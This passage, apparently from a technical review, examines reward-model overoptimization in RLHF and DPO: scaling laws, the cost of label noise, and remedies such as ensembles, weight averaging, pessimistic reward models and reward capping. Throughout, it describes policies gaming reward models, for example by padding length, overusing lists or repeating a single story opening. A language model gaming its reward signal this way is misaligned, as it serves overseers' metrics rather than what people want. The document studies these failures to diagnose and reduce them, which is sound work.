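DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found overoptimization. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

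Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the policy often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so the results don't favor either formula.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. In small models, answer length also explained more of the score that DPO implicitly assigns. The largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers, whereas DPO's logistic loss keeps pushing them apart however wide the gap becomes.

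People labeled these summaries, with the disagreement described earlier, so the results can't separate label noise from other causes. Rafailov and colleagues avoided conflicting labels in a toy experiment by training a small network on a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods still moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared sequences change relative to each other. Both can shrink together, and nothing in the data determines where the lost probability goes.

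### A law for the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the formula for data size that the 2022 experiments had lacked. It builds on the limit given earlier for responses with independent Gaussian qualities of standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, a budget of K nats and a fraction p of responses that fit each prompt, the gold gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

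The proof is short and has two parts, one of which concerns the KL budget. The reference policy chooses responses without regard to their quality, so the quality of its choice is Gaussian. For every t > 0, a standard inequality limits the gain of any policy within K nats of the reference policy to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other part concerns the data. On average, only responses that appear in the comparisons can produce a gain, and at most about 2pM of them fit the prompt. The expected maximum of that many independent Gaussian values gives the limit with log(1 + 2pM). Neither part assumes that the labels are correct.

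To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 responses. Clean labels reveal their complete ranking, and the policy samples as many of the suitable ones as its budget allows and returns the best. Its gain for large budgets is about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M))))

The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so this falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

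With noisy labels, the construction ranks each response by the share of its comparisons it won, and the errors average out as the number of responses grows. However, the formal guarantee is only useful when the number of responses is very large. If the noise flips about a third of the labels, the proof's upper bound on the loss at 774 responses is more than a thousand standard deviations of quality. The actual loss would be a small fraction of one standard deviation, because each response is compared with 773 others.

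The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and paired them so that each response appeared only once. They increased the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained each proxy for one pass over the pairs. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

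For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a linear function of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a linear function of √M and 57.1% for one of M. For the two larger proxies, the √log M fit explained 98.9% and 97.2%. Results were similar when the team replaced best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, calculated on the same 8,192 responses.

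The team then drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The fit was slightly worse, at 95.1% for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the middle one. They did not test the largest proxy with these noisy labels.

The data hardly distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels and 95.4% with noisy ones, and neither fit differed significantly from that of √log M. Tests favored √log M for the larger proxies with clean labels. But over the measured range, √log M is nearly a straight-line function of log M, and the two never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They would differ more after another thousandfold increase in comparisons, which would add 85% of the measured rise if √log M is right and 111% if log M is.

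A good fit also doesn't confirm the theoretical model. In that model, a policy gains nothing on new prompts with new responses, but the real proxies did help there because they generalize, which the model represents only loosely through p. The number of prompts and the number of updates also changed along with M. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data received one update and the proxy with the most received 500.

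These measurements are relevant to four of the theory's predictions: random label noise does little harm, the harm is smaller for larger models, more data raises the peak gold reward, and gold reward levels off instead of falling.

### How much random noise costs

The fits by Aouad and colleagues describe the shape of the curve with noisy labels, but the harm from noise is how much it lowers the curve. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of summaries and chat replies, added errors to the labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the result by DPO. With less than 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered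 it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% noise.

Nishimori and colleagues found a smaller decline. When they flipped 20% of the labels in HH-RLHF, DPO's win rate fell by 2.7 points. On a second dataset, it fell from 60.3% to 58.3% with 20% of labels flipped and to 55.5% with 40% flipped.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern of small losses that grow faster near 50%. In the earlier classification example, a flip rate of ε multiplied the value of each comparison by (1 - 2ε)². At 20% flips, 300,000 comparisons are then equivalent to 108,000 clean ones, and at 40% they are equivalent to 12,000. If the attainable gold reward is proportional to √log M, it falls by 4% at 20% flips, 14% at 40%, and 20% at 45%. Moderate noise lowers the reward only slightly, partly because the data effectively lost to noise would have added little to it.

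Gao and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that errors concentrated in close pairs did about as much harm as the same number of uniformly random flips. In their experiments, a stronger KL penalty generally didn't reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it. The KL result agrees with the Gaussian model, in which fitted noise lowers the gain at every KL divergence, so staying closer to the reference policy can't recover the lost gain.

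The evidence therefore supports the prediction that moderate random noise does little harm, but it doesn't establish that memorized noise is harmless. Testing that would require training reward models until they reproduce the flipped labels, optimizing against them, and estimating a and b. The Gaussian model predicts that noise lowers a and leaves b at zero. If rare features let individual errors cause reward hacking, b should also rise.

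### Whether larger models suffer less from noise

Extra capacity can protect a model from label noise because the memorized errors spread over more directions. Larger reward models seem to hold up better under optimization. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used the same RLHF recipe with each. The largest led to the best style-corrected scores on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, but answer length was much more stable with the largest. The largest also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a math competition but made almost no difference to coding.

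Generative reward models show a similar trend. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Each judge was then used to train a policy with online DPO, which repeatedly compares new answers from the current policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger judges generally led to stories that the gold model rated higher, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

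In a fit to all the main runs, doubling the size of a judge that answers immediately added 136 Elo points, which means winning 69% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Judges that reason before answering improved less steadily with size, and the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

Larger reward models are not always harder to exploit, however. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a weakness of reward models. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. In most categories, the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters. The models come from different families, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

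None of these results tests the prediction about noise. In the experiments by the OpenAI team and by Raychev and colleagues, the proxies learned from labels supplied by the gold model, so larger proxies must have done better mostly for some reason other than tolerating annotators' errors, such as matching the gold model more closely. NVIDIA varied the size of the reward model but not the amount of label noise. Aouad and colleagues varied label noise for two sizes of proxy, but their fits don't measure how much gold reward each size lost to noise.

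### How far more data raises the peak

More comparisons raised the peak in both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments. Almost any theory predicts this, so how fast the peak rises with more comparisons is a better test of a theory than whether it rises.

In the regression example with a million tail directions, 1,000 labels were enough for a policy with a budget of 10 nats to get 99.5% of the possible gain. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak kept rising as the number of comparisons grew to 300,000, even with clean labels. The regression example is easier because ten features determine quality and the reward model has all ten from the start. A real reward model has to learn which features of a text matter, and this seems to take much more data than averaging out noise.

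This slow growth also means that raising the peak takes much more data. If the gold gain follows √log M with no added constant, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

### Why gold reward falls even with clean labels

If the only errors in the scores were small, random and unrelated to quality, more optimization would never lower gold reward, which would keep rising or, if the reward model can't generalize, level off. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists the four ways gold reward can change as n grows in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

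Their theorem rules out any other shape if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. They state it for every bounded gold reward, which is too broad, because if average quality rises, falls and rises again, the best-of-n curve can do the same. Under the narrower condition, a curve that rises and then falls means that the answers with the very highest proxy scores are worse, on average, than those that score slightly lower.

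Experiments often find this decline, including the 2022 experiments and some in which the gold reward is not another model's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* measured whether the answers that best-of-n selected were correct. On a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512, a KL divergence of only about 5 nats. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model was trained on human feedback about general conversations, so noisy labels and unfamiliar tasks could both have contributed.

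Raychev and colleagues found that the gold model's ratings also fell with a newer kind of judge, one that reasons before choosing. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind reached 803 Elo points and then dropped to 501. An intermediate version of such a judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs and a later version on 82.3%, but the intermediate version trained a better policy. The judges had learned from stories written by people but then had to compare stories written by a policy that changed throughout training.

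Annotator noise can't have caused the fall in the 2022 experiments, because the gold model defined true quality and every training label agreed with it. Overoptimization can therefore occur without fitted label noise. The remaining possible causes are finite data and model misfit, meaning that the proxy can't represent the gold reward or extends the wrong pattern to new answers.

Finite data alone need not make gold reward fall. In the construction by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy reward of each response is its expected quality given the comparisons. Any policy's gold reward, averaged over the possible true qualities, then equals its proxy reward, so this average can't fall while proxy reward rises. A response that no comparison covers gets the average score, so optimization doesn't favor it. For gold reward to fall, the reward model must score some poorly covered responses too high.

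Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, which can easily extend familiar patterns, such as a preference for length, to unfamiliar answers without lowering the score where the evidence is thin. More data helps if it includes the answers that an optimized policy will produce, and a larger reward model helps if it can learn where a pattern stops holding. Overoptimization fell with both more data and larger reward models in the 2022 experiments, so the results don't show whether limited data or limited model size matters more.

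*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence for misfit. During reinforcement learning, the researchers periodically retrained the reward model on its comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy was likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summaries and chat. If the reward model could represent the true reward, ordinary training on enough data would find it, and reweighting would help little. Reweighting is useful when the model can fit some answers only by fitting others less well.

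Clean labels don't rule out every kind of harmful memorization, though. A proxy with 3 million parameters can't reproduce all the distinctions of a gold model with 6 billion. When a correct label depends on a distinction the proxy can't make, it can't be distinguished from a random error by any method that trains the proxy. With enough passes, the proxy might memorize such labels through irrelevant features, just as it would memorize an annotator's mistake. The 2022 experiments exclude annotator mistakes as the cause, but they don't exclude memorization of these correct labels.

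### What synthetic judges and short searches can miss

A gold model makes these measurements affordable, but it has its own flaws. In the riddle from the 2022 experiments, best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. If a proxy shares such a flaw, a policy that exploits it raises both rewards, and the exploit looks like improvement. The OpenAI team notes that the setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. Both limitations probably make overoptimization look milder than it would with human judges.

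The story experiments by Raychev and colleagues give a more striking example. In one successful run, the gold model gave its highest ratings to a version of the policy that opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold model had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes, but all those votes were on stories by people. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare the policies from the two kinds of judges, it preferred the gold model's favorites in only 42 of 80 cases.

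The length of training also limits what the experiments can show about benign overfitting. Aouad and colleagues trained every proxy for a single pass, so their results with 33.6% noise probably concern reward models that average over errors rather than memorize them.

Their optimization was also milder than full training. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the reference policy, and it can select only from answers that policy has produced. The same limit applies to the exact KL-penalized solution, which the team calculated on the same samples. The whole test contained about a million answers, so an error that affects one answer in a million would have turned up about once and hardly changed the average. Reinforcement learning could make that answer the policy's usual response with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

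## What the remedies reveal about the cause

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. Each addresses only some kinds of error, so how well it works is evidence about which errors cause reward hacking. If the cause is errors that vary at random from one reward model to the next, averaging several models should stop it. Averaging should help much less if all the models learn the same bias, or if they all incorrectly score answers unlike those in the training data.

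### What averaging can remove

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores developers combine, most simply by averaging them. Suppose each model's error on an answer has variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of an average of k models then has variance

v × (ρ + (1 - ρ)/k)

If each reward model's error has variance v, averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth of v. With a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of errors, the variance only falls to 84% of v, and adding more models can't bring it below 80% of v.

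Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for the policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As an ensemble grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. Individual models' errors stop mattering if that average equals the true reward, but the policy learns any bias the average contains. For an ensemble of k models, the remaining gap shrinks like 1/√k, but the constant factor can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score. With scores between -2 and 2 and β = 0.5, that is about 6,000, so the theorem guarantees little for an ensemble of five.

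Members of an ensemble can also fit the same label noise, because developers usually train them all on the same comparisons and change only the random seed. In the linear regression example, members trained this way would be identical, because the data have only one minimum-norm interpolator. Averaging them would therefore remove none of the memorized errors.

Training the reward models on separate data would make a large difference. In an earlier example, the reward model gave a rare phrase a bonus of 2.7 because an annotator had overrated one answer that contained it. If five models each train on a different fifth of the data, only one learns this bonus, and the average bonus is 0.54. With a budget of 10 nats, the optimal policy then uses the phrase in about 0.6% of its answers instead of 73%.

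Real networks depend on their seeds, so ensemble members trained on the same labels memorize partly different things. Still, ensembling is not a clear-cut test of whether label noise is the cause. An ensemble can fail even when label noise is the cause, because all its members may have memorized the same wrong choices. It can also succeed when the cause is something else, since different seeds produce different reward models even if every label is correct.

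### Ensembles with clean and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2022 overoptimization experiments with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and added a condition with 25% of the labels flipped. Each proxy trained for five passes over 46,000 comparisons, which gave it more opportunity to memorize wrong labels than a single pass would. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different seeds, which changed the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the comparisons.

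The team combined the reward models' scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The average is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the variance-penalized score is 0 with a multiplier of 0.5. But if all five models wrongly give the answer a 6, all three methods give it a 6.

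With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of a typical single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With clean labels, none of the three rules led to overoptimization, even at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, averaging the scores led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score and penalizing variance did not.

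Those two cautious rules differ from the average only where members disagree, so the overoptimization that remained after averaging must have come from answers that only some members overrated. Flipping labels seems to have added more of these errors than averaging five members could remove. This is some of the best evidence that fitting label noise contributes to overoptimization. But ensembles also helped when the labels were clean, so label noise can't be the whole explanation.

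Overoptimization was harder to fix in reinforcement learning. Most runs stayed below 150 nats, a much larger range than the 8.4 nats of best-of-n. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only in combination with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). In the noisy condition, a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The cautious rules were probably not enough on their own partly because the ensemble members start to make the same mistakes far from the training data. Reinforcement learning is also less efficient. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it fell well short of the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence, while best-of-n came close.

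### Errors that every member shares

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model both labeled the comparisons and defined true quality, so the labels had no systematic bias for all the ensemble members to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A penalty much like sum-to-zero regularization kept the members' scores on a common scale.

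At the largest size, the 25 models correctly ordered 71.4% of held-out pairs of Reddit summaries on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time. The training comparisons had determined how to score familiar answers but not those that optimization selects.

For summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a bigger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds, and to 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained with different seeds.

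Pretraining seeds probably help more because they change the features. All fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network start from the same features, so if those features barely distinguish a thorough summary from a padded one, every copy is likely to confuse the two. A different pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the sample of text the network reads, which leads to different features and different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model picked the best of n answers, models with the same pretraining rated its choices much more highly than models with different pretraining did. New pretraining seeds therefore lower ρ in the formula, while extra fine-tuning seeds only raise k. Both kinds of ensemble learned from the same labels, so the advantage doesn't come from cleaner data.

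Even pretraining ensembles did not end reward hacking. A chat policy trained on one formatted about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of both their summaries and the passages they copied from the posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

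These habits seem to have different origins. Annotators preferred slightly longer summaries, so the policy exaggerated a real pattern in the labels. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple preference for lists in the labels doesn't explain the increase. Several members must have generalized some other pattern in the same wrong way.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that penalizing disagreement did little to help with this, and that a plain average usually did about as well as the more cautious rules. They point to earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimated it far from the training data. Their main judge model may also have missed some reward hacking, because it was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles. A different language model, not trained on those preferences, found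 more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. It works only if the members start from the same pretrained network, because otherwise the same weight can have unrelated functions in different models. Weight averaging therefore can't use the different pretraining seeds that helped most in the previous experiments.

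The paper directly measures memorized preferences, which is rare. The team flipped 25% of the labels in a set of summary comparisons, trained two reward models on the result, and checked which training labels the models reproduced. The models matched about 90% of the correct labels and between 45% and 49% of the flipped ones. They ordered about 77% of new pairs correctly, so without memorization they would have matched about 23% of the flipped labels. They had therefore memorized a substantial share of the wrong choices but were far from fitting every training label.

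The averaged weights reproduced fewer flipped labels than the averaged scores did, by at most about four percentage points. They also ordered new pairs slightly better, by less than one point on summaries from unfamiliar models.

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which each training run learns some features and misses others. If a fraction p of runs learn a feature, averaging the runs' scores multiplies its influence by p. Averaging their weights multiplies it by p², because the feature has to survive averaging in both the network's internal representations and its last layer. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence with averaged scores but only 4% with averaged weights, while a feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence either way. Weight averaging can thus suppress memorization that differs between runs,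 but not a wrong label that every run memorizes in the same way. The team acknowledges that it would also preserve a shared preference for length.

A policy trained on the weight average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on the best single model. The team did not flip any labels in this test, so the gain doesn't depend on removing artificial noise. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise peak performance. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is limited because the team used only two members in those to save computation, though a weight average of two models also did better than a two-member ensemble.

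### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

An ensemble can flag an overrated answer only if its members disagree. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for overrated answers directly. They start with an ordinary reward model, use it to select answers by best-of-64, and then fine-tune it to minimize

(average score of selected answers - average score of reference answers) + c × loss on the comparisons

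They repeat this as the selected answers change. Lowering the selected answers' scores reduces the total unless it makes the model fit the comparisons much worse. Good answers that resemble the training data therefore keep their high scores, while answers the data barely cover get lower ones.

The team trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty, and a larger language model compared the results with human-written summaries. The starting policy won 25.6% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the win rates and KL divergences were:

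| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% at 9 nats | 7.2% at 193 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% at 12 nats | 40.8% at 114 nats |

The pessimistic model learned from the same comparisons and labels, yet it prevented the collapse. This suggests that most of the damage came from overrated answers that the data hardly covered. A policy 114 nats from the reference did as well as one 9 nats away, so a large shift isn't harmful in itself.

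Memorized errors could still have contributed. If a false bonus comes from one mislabeled comparison, removing the bonus raises the loss on only that comparison, so the method would probably remove it too. The best win rates with the two reward models were 40.8% and 40.2%, so pessimism mostly replaced the KL penalty instead of improving on it. In direct comparisons, the pessimistic policy won between 50% and 72% of the time against the starting policy and five alternatives.

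Too much pessimism can also do harm. Robust optimization usually maximizes the worst-case reward over all reward functions within some distance of the learned one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimizes the worst-case regret, which is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy under the same reward function. Suppose two answers score 1 and 0.8, and the scores may be wrong by a total of 1. Maximizing the worst-case reward gives each answer a probability of 50%, regardless of which one scored higher, while minimizing the worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring answer 60%.

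In the experiments, gold reward peaked at 1.43 with the regret method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. It peaked at only 0.79 with the worst-case method. The policy trained with that method avoided errors partly by giving up improvements that the reward model had judged correctly.

### Retraining the reward model for new answers

The periodic retraining in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses importance weights. It multiplies each comparison's loss by the probability of the two answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the original policy. With enough data, this would be equivalent to training on comparisons of the current policy's answers.

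For 1-billion-parameter models that summarize Reddit posts, the average win rate over three seeds rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%. The gold model labeled every pair without random flips, so this gain can't come from removing annotator noise.

But the method also changes the KL penalty. Each time it retrains the reward model, it starts measuring divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a test with one seed, standard training reached 59.6%, updating only the reference policy reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore required no change to the reward model. The other 4.2 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment, which was about two to three points.

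The importance weights were also very weak. Exact probability ratios for long texts vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate the training, so the researchers capped the ratios and raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison whose answers have become e^100 times less likely still keeps about 90% of its weight, and no comparison's weight can increase by more than about 0.2%. No test retrained the reward model with equal weights. If retraining starts from a new seed, it replaces one set of random errors with another, so it may work partly like an ensemble. These results are therefore weaker evidence for model misfit than the overall improvement suggests.

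### Capping the reward

Developers can also limit the reward any answer can receive without changing the reward model. For example, passing the score through the logistic function keeps it between 0 and 1. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(score/β), so at β = 0.5, overrating an answer by 3 multiplies its weight by about 400. If a cap limits the error to 1, the factor is at most 7.4.

A cap works well against rare, extreme errors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gained about 15 in false reward by drawing 1% of its answers from a group with errors above 1,000. With rewards capped between 0 and 1, those answers could add at most 0.01.

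Applying a logistic function to the reward scores doesn't change their order, so best-of-n still returns the same answers. It also leaves a moderate bias, such as a preference for longer answers, largely in place. A policy under a KL penalty will still move toward whatever the reward model overrates, though perhaps more slowly.

A hard cap can change the outcome by creating ties. In the earlier example with three outputs, the worst had the highest proxy reward at 0.64, the best had 0.62, and the other had 0.48. With a cap of 0.6, the best and worst outputs tie. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy keeps the best and worst in their original ratio of 49 to 2, and average quality rises to 0.88 instead of falling to 0.4. This works because the best output also reaches the cap and the reference policy rarely produces the worst one. A cap of 0.65 would change nothing, and a cap of 0.45 would give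 all three outputs the same reward.

Viswanathan and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Clipping worked when the spurious reward for hedging was weak but failed when it was stronger. Discretization creates ties throughout the range of scores, so it can also remove false differences below the cap.

### How well the tests separate the causes

Removing random variation between reward models brings limited gains. In the best-of-n tests on human-labeled summaries, the best ensemble cut the share of comparisons lost to the starting policy from 14.7% to 10%. Limiting the shift or correcting for it matters much more when reinforcement learning is unconstrained. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, adding either a KL penalty or a pessimistic reward model raised the win rate from 7% to about 40%. The setups differ too much to calculate from these figures how much of the problem each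 cause explains. Neither approach removes a preference for long summaries that the annotators themselves showed.

Most of the remedies act on more than one cause. The reward models in an ensemble tend to score unfamiliar answers differently, so penalizing those differences also limits the policy's shift toward such answers. A KL penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar answers in general, including those scored too highly because the reward model memorized a labeling mistake. Iterative data smoothing is more specific, since it targets random label errors.

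In their ensemble experiment with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues gave every member the same flipped labels. To isolate the effect of memorized noise, researchers could draw new flips for each member while keeping the comparisons, the flip rate and the seeds the same, and train both kinds of ensemble until they reproduce their labels. Averaging would then remove most of the memorized noise in the new ensemble but not in the original one. The new ensemble would have better information, so its gold reward should be higher at every KL divergence. If memorized noise also causes reward hacking, the new ensemble's gold reward should start to fall much later, or not at all. If both ensembles start to fall at about the same point, the cause must be an error that redrawing the flips doesn't change.
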